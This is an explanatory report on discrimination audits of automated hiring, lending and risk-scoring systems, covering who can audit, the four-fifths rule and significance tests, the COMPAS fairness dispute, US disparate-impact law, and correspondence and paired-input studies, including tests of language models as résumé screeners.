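# Auditing AI Decision Systems for Discrimination: Who Should Do It and Which Disciplines Are Equipped

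## What is a discrimination audit, and who could carry it out?

A discrimination audit, or bias audit, examines decision-making software against a stated standard of equal treatment in order to hold someone to account for the result. The software scores, ranks or sorts people such as job applicants, borrowers, benefit claimants, tenants, patients and defendants. It can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it, and this is rarely visible in a single decision.

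Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells recruitment software to employers, in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

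For any one of those rejections, Mobley knows that he applied and was turned down. He does not know who else applied, how the software scored them, or what would have happened to the same application with a different name and date of birth. His age might explain the rejection, but so might a missing qualification or a strong field of applicants. The employer can hardly tell either, because it sees a shortlist that looks the same whether the software left Mobley off for a good reason or a bad one.

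A disparity between groups only exists across many decisions, so studying the one case more carefully would not help. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define one common measure, the fairness gap, as the difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average for another. That difference can't be estimated from a single query, and even a hundred rejections of the same man would provide data about only one of the groups.

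Developers also tend to know more about a system than the organisations using it, and those organisations usually know more than the people affected, according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators. The organisations usually know more than the regulator, too.

### Systems, groups and two kinds of discrimination

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely shapes a decision about a person by producing a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. The developer is the organisation that builds it, often a vendor with many customers. The deployer is the employer, lender, agency or other body that uses it on people. In Mobley's case, Workday is the developer and each employer is a deployer. A recruiter may still make the final decision, so the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum treats the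 software as part of a wider "decision architecture" that can include human review.

The law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, such as race, sex, age and disability. A protected group is a set of people who share one of these traits. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of such a trait. For example, a résumé screener commits disparate treatment if it lowers an application's score when only the name is changed, from Emily to Lakisha.

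Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. European law has a similar concept called "indirect discrimination". Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit-scoring model that maximises overall profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants. The model was trained on data shaped by redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, and it can produce this result without using race as an input. A gap in approval rates does not establish disparate impact by itself, because the lender may still be able to justify the practice.

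An auditor can find one kind of discrimination and miss another. Ferrara argues that deleting the protected trait from the data does not guarantee equal treatment, because other features act as proxies for it, as a postcode can for race. A model can also approve two groups at the same rate while judging them by different logic. If it marks one group up on one feature and down on another so that the biases cancel, an auditor who compares only approval rates will pass it.

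### What makes an examination an audit

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. ISO, the international standards body, gives a more general definition in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which adds that the process must be systematic, documented and based on objective evidence. Together, these definitions give an audit four parts: a target, a standard, evidence, and someone with the power to act on the finding.

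An audit has to target a particular system. Birhane and colleagues excluded studies of hypothetical models that researchers had trained themselves from their survey of the academic literature, but they accepted stand-ins. For example, one audit of Proctorio, a commercial product, examined OpenCV, its underlying open-source software.

Audit standards range from a loose set of principles to a number, such as the US four-fifths rule of thumb for comparing groups' pass rates. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's view is that an auditor without an agreed standard can give only advice, not assurance. The evidence might be records of past decisions, responses to test applications, internal documents or the code itself. ISO requires evidence that others can verify.

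Under ISO's definition, an audit ends once the auditor has compared the evidence with the criteria, but writers on AI also want audits to lead to accountability. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that accountability exists only where some forum can demand information, discuss it with the party responsible, and impose a sanction. The forum can be a regulator, a court, or a manager reviewing a development team. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for DNA-analysis software, places the evaluation inside a process in which the audited organisation faces consequences or has to act on the outcome. Without either, the claim that a system has passed an audit can become "audit washing", or false assurance for a bad product. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies, along with examples from journalism, government, law firms and consultancies,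 and concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability they aim for.

This definition requires only limited independence. The auditors may work for the same company as the engineers, as long as they are adequately separate from the team that built the system or the audit is a separate process from the engineering. How much this independence helps in practice is a different question.

Three related activities are often called audits too. One is the impact assessment, which is mostly a forecast. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal modelled on environmental assessment. Before a system goes into use, the organisation describes the system's purpose and data, the harms it could do to different populations, and the arrangements for monitoring and redress. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private firms that use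 credit or insurance scoring, to carry out an impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. An auditor can also work before launch but has to check evidence against a standard, whereas an assessor may do no more than describe what is likely to happen. The distinction is not firm, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum lists impact assessment among the methods of what it calls a governance audit.

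Developers test a product as part of building it. They have traditionally tested for accuracy, but a model can be highly accurate on average and still discriminate against particular groups. Developers could also test for disparities, and might use the same calculations as an auditor. Such a test becomes an audit when people separate from the builders carry it out and someone is accountable for the result.

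An audit generally describes a system on a given date, whereas continuous monitoring tracks it over time. Developers retrain many models on new data, some of them weekly or even daily, and after retraining the earlier results may no longer hold. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses the word "assurance" rather than "audit" for an ongoing process aimed at improvement, because "audit" suggests an occasional, backward-looking inspection aimed at punishment. Looking backward is still useful when the concern is discrimination, since a rejected applicant wants to know about the version of the system that rejected them.

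### From matched testers to algorithms

Discrimination audits descend from a kind of field experiment rather than from accountancy. In the United States of the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups worked with researchers to document race relations in their own communities. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts that these groups relied on information and persuasion because civil rights had no statutory protection yet. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large housing studies with testers. In the classic design, two people who are as alike as possible except for race approach the same landlord and record how the landlord treats each of them. Because one pair proves little, the researchers repeat the exercise many times and look for a trend.

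Researchers sent testers to employers too, but any two people differ in more than one respect, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Written applications avoid both problems. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the names. Résumés with Black-sounding names received far fewer callbacks than those with white-sounding names.

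The method covers only part of the process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 such studies of hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer, though substantial further discrimination happened after the callback. An audit of only a résumé screener would likewise miss any discrimination later in the hiring process.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, carried the idea over to online platforms. Others had already run studies of this kind: Penn HCI's *AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, credits Latanya Sweeney with finding in 2013 that a search for a Black-sounding name was 25% more likely than one for a white-sounding name to bring up a Google ad hinting at an arrest record. Sandvig and colleagues supplied a general proposal and a set of designs. Their opening example was SABRE, the flight-booking system through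 which American Airlines steered travel agents towards its own flights. US regulators responded in 1984 by making the ranking criteria available to anyone who asked. Modern platforms guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so the paper laid out five ways to investigate one:

- read the code, if the company discloses it;
- ask users what the platform showed them, or collect it from their browsers with their consent;
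- send the platform repeated automated queries and save the results ("scraping");
- write programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), which is the tester study in software form;
- recruit large numbers of real people to act as testers.

Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourced audits were the most promising. They doubted that reading code would reveal much, because harmful behaviour can come from the combination of an algorithm and its data. Scraping and sock puppet accounts risked breaching the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that most researchers have continued to infer a platform's behaviour from its outputs, and few have read its code.

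The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one named company. Sandvig and colleagues compared algorithm audits to investigative reporting or a prosecution, and expected organised opposition from companies. Vecchione and colleagues note that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit, even when the researcher only observes.

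### The candidates for the job

Five kinds of auditor could examine a system like the one Mobley complains of.

- The developer has the code, the training data and the engineers who can repair a fault, but it is judging its own product and, as Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, found of internal audits generally, it does not usually publish the results.
- The deployer holds the records of real applicants and can stop using the tool, but it often knows little about how a bought-in system works.
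- A commissioned auditor, meaning an outside firm or team that the developer or deployer chooses and pays, brings specialist skill and gains access by contract, but lacks freedom from a client who, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warn, may also hide the findings behind a non-disclosure agreement.
- An independent researcher, whether an academic, a journalist or a campaign group, chooses the target without owing the company anything, but typically struggles for access and has little legal protection if the company retaliates.
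- A regulator has legal power, which in the case of the UK's competition authority extends to demanding data and code and compelling people to attend interviews, but it lacks the capacity to inspect more than a limited range of systems.

Public agencies are a special case because the deployer is part of the state. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that US agencies set up their own audit units, but warns that in-house auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review. It proposes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, and the agencies' inspectors general provide the outside check.

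Much of the literature sorts auditors by "party" instead. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call an audit first-party if an internal team does it, second-party if a contractor does it, and third-party if the auditor has no contractual relationship with the audited organisation. Birhane and colleagues distinguish only between auditors with and without a contract, so they count a hired outside firm as an "internal" auditor. ISO also uses the party labels but defines them differently. Its second party is someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier, and its third parties include certification bodies.

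| Who does the audit | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | ISO |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | First-party | First-party |
| An employer checking a tool it buys | No clear label | Second-party |
| A firm that the developer hires | Second-party | First-party if it acts on the developer's behalf, third-party if it is an independent certifier |
| An academic or journalist | Third-party | No obvious place |
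| A regulator | Third-party | Third-party |

The confusion matters because companies use these terms in advertising. Pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, promoted a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that it had funded and that several of its employees had co-written. Researchers objected in an open letter. Even Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who report the episode, describe New York City's hiring law as requiring third-party audits, although the auditor's client under that law is ordinarily the employer or the vendor.

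## When does a statistic show discrimination?

Anyone examining a hiring tool usually starts by calculating each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool passes or approves. Dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate gives its impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of New York City's mandatory hiring audits, gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

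Some tools produce only a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, New York's rules count everyone who scores above the median as selected. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates could therefore publish an impact ratio for a cut-off it never uses.

### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 0.8 has a special status in the United States because of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted them jointly. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact, if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above four-fifths.

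The agencies allowed for exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying, since people who never apply don't appear in the selection rate. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers or if a special recruitment drive has made one group's applicants unusual. For example, an employer that advertises a specialist job widely to women may attract many who lack the training, which lowers women's selection rate.

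The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note, and New York's law requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. The guidelines also leave out age and disability, so the rule applies only to race among the three grounds on which Mobley is suing Workday.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

Suppose a tool passes 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold, but the tool would have met the threshold if it had passed one more woman. An auditor needs a way to tell whether a gap like this is likely to persist with future applicants.

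The usual method is a two-sample test for a difference in proportions. It starts by assuming that both groups have the same underlying chance of passing, and measures how surprising the observed gap would be if that were true. Call the two selection rates s₁ and s₂, the numbers of applicants n₁ and n₂, and the selection rate of everyone together p. The test statistic is then:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

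The denominator is the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone, and it shrinks as the groups grow. If the groups have the same chance of passing, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so auditors conventionally call a gap "statistically significant" when z is outside that range.

For the 20 applicants above, p is 0.4 and the denominator is 0.22, so z is 0.2 / 0.22, or about 0.9. The table compares this with two larger pools.

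| Higher group | Lower group | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.8 | 1.4 | No (exactly on the line) | No |
| 500 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.84 | 3.6 | No | Yes |

The ratio looks worst in the case with the least evidence. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. If the tool had passed both groups at the same rate, 80 more people in the group with the lower pass rate would have passed.

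Auditors combine the two measures in different ways. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. None of the three cases in the table would meet that standard, but under the Uniform Guidelines an agency could treat the 1,000-applicant case as adverse impact if it judged the loss of 80 places practically important.

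Statistical significance does not measure how serious a gap is. If a tool passed 50% of one group and 49% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each, z would be about 4.5 even though the impact ratio would be 0.98. A low z does not show that a tool is fair, either. If a tool passes 50% of one group and 40% of another, the result will not be significant until each group has about 190 applicants. Few employers will have that many applicants from a group such as disabled Black women over 40.

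Ferrara argues that comparing a single number with a fixed threshold leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. He proposes choosing the test by sample size, with a standard significance test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. The auditor would also calculate the smallest disparity the data could reveal. If a group is too small, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive, which is more useful to a regulator than a pass.

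### Which decisions belong together?

Combining applicants from many jobs gives an auditor a larger sample, but it can also hide discrimination. Suppose a developer sells one screening tool for two kinds of job, and each kind has 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Warehouse jobs | Finance jobs | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group B | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
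| Lowest impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The pooled figures for the two groups are equal. Within each job, however, one group's impact ratio is 0.67 and z is about 2.8, so the tool fails both tests in both jobs. Group A's higher selection rate in finance does not help a person from group A who wants warehouse work.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should calculate impact ratios separately for each position, because the US guidelines were meant for finding discrimination by a single employer. They illustrate the problem with a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could show no disparity when the two positions are pooled. They also found that pooling concealed disparities in real data from Pymetrics.

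Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool passes 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of finance applicants, whichever group they belong to. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. If 80 from group A apply for warehouse jobs and 20 for finance, and group B's numbers are the opposite, the tool passes 52 people from group A and 28 from group B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, only because the groups applied for different jobs. This is a form of Simpson's paradox.

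Testing each job separately leaves fewer people in each comparison and increases the number of tests. An auditor who tests 400 jobs at the 5% level should expect about 20 significant results even if the tool is fair. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold for significance so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the flagged jobs are false alarms.

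Auditors face a similar choice between testing a hiring process as a whole and testing each stage. Under the Uniform Guidelines, if the whole process for a job shows no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine its separate parts. They could therefore miss software that rejects too many women if later interviewers favoured women.

### Errors and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. Employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so hiring audits rarely go beyond comparing these rates. In criminal justice, researchers can sometimes follow people for long enough to compare predictions with what happened.

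COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Judges use the scores to help decide matters such as release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. The predictions were correct for 59% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants, but the types of error differed between the two groups.

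ProPublica concluded that the risk assessment tool COMPAS was biased because the differences in both of its error rates disadvantaged Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants (the false positive rate). Among people who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants as lower risk, compared with 47.7% of white defendants (the false negative rate).

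Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. The company showed that people COMPAS labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity. Other researchers defended COMPAS using a related property, calibration, which requires people with the same score to be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Chouldechova found that COMPAS approximately satisfied both properties in ProPublica's data.

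ProPublica and Northpointe were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. In its response to Northpointe, ProPublica pointed out that the product's customers are mainly judges, and that the results look very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

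*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error also changes the share of people in each risk category who reoffend, which Northpointe relied on. It barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### Why the measures conflict

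When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool can't have both predictive parity and equal error rates, so Northpointe could not have made COMPAS satisfy everyone's definition of fairness.

For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 40 in group B will reoffend. These proportions, 50% and 40%, are the groups' base rates. Suppose also that in each group, the tool labels 60% of future reoffenders high risk, and 60% of the people it labels high risk reoffend.

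| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 40 |
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 40 |
| Of those, how many reoffend | 30 (60%) | 24 (60%) |
| Of those, how many do not | 20 | 16 |
| False negative rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

People labeled high risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is one and a half times as likely to be labeled high risk as such a person in the other group. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool labels more of its members high risk. Since the same proportion of these labels is wrong in both groups, group A receives more wrong labels, and they are spread over fewer people who won't reoffend.

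The general version takes only a few steps. Let p be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV the share of high-risk people who reoffend (the "positive predictive value"). As shares of the whole group:

- the people correctly labelled high risk are p(1 − FNR);
- the people wrongly labelled high risk are (1 − p) × FPR.

By the definition of PPV, the wrong labels divided by the correct ones must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Putting the two expressions into that ratio and rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

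FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p is not, FPR has to differ, unless the tool's high-risk labels are never wrong, which makes FPR zero for everyone. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the PPV and FNR from the table, those base rates would give false positive rates of 42% and 26%, fairly close to what ProPublica reported. The base rates are probably too high, since they come from the dataset with the error, but the conflict requires only that they differ.

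Equalising the error rates instead shifts the disparity to the accuracy of the high-risk label. Suppose the tool has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. It will label 40 people in group A high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 36 people in group B, of whom 24 reoffend. A person labelled high risk then has a 75% chance of reoffending in group A and a 67% chance in group B.

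Raising the threshold doesn't eliminate the imbalance in error rates either. Some critics said ProPublica had set its threshold for "higher risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at the higher one they preferred.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that applies to the scores themselves, without a cut-off. Suppose a score is a calibrated probability in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 reoffend. Each group's average score must then equal its base rate, p. Suppose also that reoffenders have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that everyone else has the same average score, y. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y). This can hold for two different values of p only if the bracket is zero, so y = 0 and x = 1, which is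 perfect prediction.

### What the auditor has to decide

An auditor who reports that a tool is "fair" has chosen a definition of fairness, whether or not the report mentions it. Chouldechova regards fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and argues that the choice of definition should depend on how the score affects people.

She considers a simple sentencing rule that gives low-risk defendants the minimum sentence and high-risk defendants the maximum. If the range is one to three years, the false positive rates in the table mean that people in group A who would not have reoffended serve about three months longer, on average, than their counterparts in group B. This is a strong reason to look at false positives in sentencing. But some risk scores are used to decide who gets extra help to avoid reoffending. A false positive then gives someone support they don't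 need, and the more serious mistake may be to overlook someone who needed it.

The same arithmetic applies to hiring. An impact ratio of 1 means equal selection rates, a standard that Chouldechova considers well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting crime. Suppose 50% of one group's applicants could do the job, but only 40% of another's could. A tool that selects both groups at the same rate can't both find the same share of capable people in each group and make equally reliable recommendations. Before accepting that trade-off, an auditor should ask where the base rates came from. If they rest on performance ratings by prejudiced managers, the apparent difference in ability may itself result from discrimination.

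### From a disparity to a legal finding

A disparity, however large, is only the start of a legal claim. In the United States, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, describes a disparate impact claim as having three steps:

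1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

In *Wards Cove* (1989), an Alaskan salmon company's cannery workers were mostly nonwhite, while its other workers were mostly white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast did not satisfy the first step, because the workers had to identify the particular hiring practice that caused it. Selection rates for one piece of software come much closer to meeting this requirement, if the auditor can separate the software's effect from that of the job advertisements or the interviews.

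The leading case on the second step is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. The employer in the warehouse example could therefore defend its impact ratio of 0.67 by showing that people with higher scores make better warehouse workers. The usual evidence is a validity study, which tests whether a score measures or predicts what it is supposed to.

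Suppose the employer succeeds, but a second version of the software predicts performance just as well and has an impact ratio of 0.9. The second version is a less discriminatory alternative, and an employer who refuses to switch to it is likely to lose at the third step. The alternative could be the original model with one problematic input removed or with a different cut-off.

There is disagreement about how good the alternative has to be. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should choose the less harmful of two procedures that are "substantially equally valid", whereas the Office of Legal Counsel would require the alternative to be equally effective, taking its cost into account. The guidelines also say that employers should look for alternatives as part of a validity study, but in court the person suing has to produce one. This is hard for a rejected applicant, who has no copy of the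 model to experiment with, while a developer can train many versions and compare them.

A disparate treatment claim depends instead on why the employer acted as it did. A statistical disparity can be part of the evidence about motive, but an employer who turned down one applicant because of her race cannot use a perfect impact ratio as a defence.

### Do numerical thresholds lead to quotas?

Critics of disparate impact law say that it pushes employers into the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel, which declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026, argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who want to avoid lawsuits will use race in their decisions to even out the results. The Supreme Court similarly warned in *Wards Cove* that if raw disparities were enough to bring a case, many employers would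 find quotas their only practical option.

The opinion's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that throwing them out was itself illegal discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

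The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the argument. According to the abstract of their reply, in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), Title VII does not require racial proportionality, and the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An employer who can show that it does may keep using it, even with an impact ratio far below 0.8.

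The critics are right that the threshold creates an incentive. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer doesn't have to validate a selection procedure that has no adverse impact, so getting the ratio above 0.8 saves money. But this incentive doesn't amount to a quota, and *Ricci* shows that courts already punish employers who discard a fair test because of its racial results. How often employers give in to the pressure is an empirical question that a single case from New Haven can't settle.

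Software makes the problem harder to avoid, because a developer can compare the racial outcomes of many models before releasing any of them. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who chose the fairer of two equally accurate models to narrow the racial gap in outcomes might be breaking the law. Yet under the third step of a disparate impact claim, an employer can be liable for refusing to choose that model.

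## How is an audit carried out, and what does it need?

An auditor can calculate selection rates from decisions a system has already made, or test the system by submitting made-up applications to an employer or directly to the software. The auditor can also study how the developer built the system and how the organisation uses it. These methods find different kinds of discrimination, and some need far more cooperation from the company than others.

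### Analysing past decisions

The auditor obtains records of who applied for each position and what the software decided, adds each applicant's race, sex or other protected trait, and compares selection rates between groups within each position.

Bommasani and colleagues did this with four years of records from Pymetrics, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning ability, and a model recommends some of them based on how they played. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers looked at each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to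 positions with this adverse impact.

This is the most direct evidence of disparate impact an auditor can get, because the applicants and the decisions are real. But the records don't show why the disparity exists. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance, so their results can't settle whether an employer could justify the gap in court. The records also include only the software's recommendations, not whom the employer hired.

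The researchers had the models as well as the records. The models always produce the same result from the same game data, so the researchers could calculate how every applicant would have done in every position. Every applicant would have been recommended by at least one model, but 4% of the people who actually applied to ten positions were rejected from all of them.

### Sending fictitious applicants to employers

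A researcher who can't get an employer's records can still apply for its jobs. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, report on more than 83,000 made-up applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Earlier experiments had mostly sampled whatever jobs were in the newspaper. Kline and colleagues applied to the same companies again and again, so that they could estimate how each one behaved. Their later paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), sets out the steps:

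1. They sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company between October 2019 and April 2021. Each vacancy was in a different US county, so that few of them would share a hiring manager.
2. They aimed to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. A first name qualified if more than 90% of the people with that name were of one race.
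3. They assigned education, work history and other details at random. The two applications in a pair therefore differed in more than the name, but over thousands of pairs those differences average out.
4. They recorded whether the company tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

The companies contacted 24% of the applicants. A distinctively Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, of which no more than about one should be a false alarm. Contact rates for men and women did not differ significantly on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Kline and colleagues later published grades for 97 named companies. The average racial gap in contact rates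 was 24% in the group with the worst grade and 3% in the group with the best.

The method tests an employer's whole first stage of hiring, including software and recruiters, so it can't show which of them is responsible for a gap. Kline and colleagues did find that the gaps varied little between the outside platforms that ran the companies' hiring websites, and they concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others. An algorithm could still disadvantage Black applicants to the same degree everywhere, and the experiment ended before employers began using language models to read résumés.

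It is also unclear whether this kind of evidence would win a disparate treatment case on its own. Kline and colleagues see it mainly as a way for regulators to decide which companies to investigate.

### Giving the software paired inputs

An auditor who can query the software directly can run the same experiment in hours. The auditor makes copies of a résumé that differ only in a protected trait or a sign of it, such as a name, and compares the software's outputs. Any consistent difference is evidence of disparate treatment.

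In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted Kline and colleagues' experiment to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real job advertisements and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had identical qualifications, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

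If a model gives both applicants the same answer, the pair contributes nothing to the gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black-named applicant in 443. Out of 24,024 pairs, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among real employers. If names made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test checks this. If b and c are the two counts, the test statistic is:

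χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5-turbo this is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. Most of the newer models also favoured women. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues point out that a screener that favours Black applicants also treats people unequally.

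These results come from tests of language models given a short, generic instruction. A commercial product adds its own instructions, scoring rules and cut-offs, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on the product itself.

The choice of what to change also matters. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. One candidate, for example, appeared as both Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead". Five language models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version twice, once in the role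 of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role.

The researchers then gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés identical wording, to measure the effect of the name, title and pronouns alone. Where they could detect an effect, it explained between about a third and three-fifths of the pay gap. For the senior HR role, they could detect it in only one of four models. An auditor who changed only the names would therefore have measured part of the gap or missed it. But a recruiter might reasonably think that a "technical lead" and a "people manager" do different jobs, so not all of the gap is necessarily discrimination.

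The two audits also suggest that a model could favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when estimating pay, so an auditor should test the decision the employer uses the software to make.
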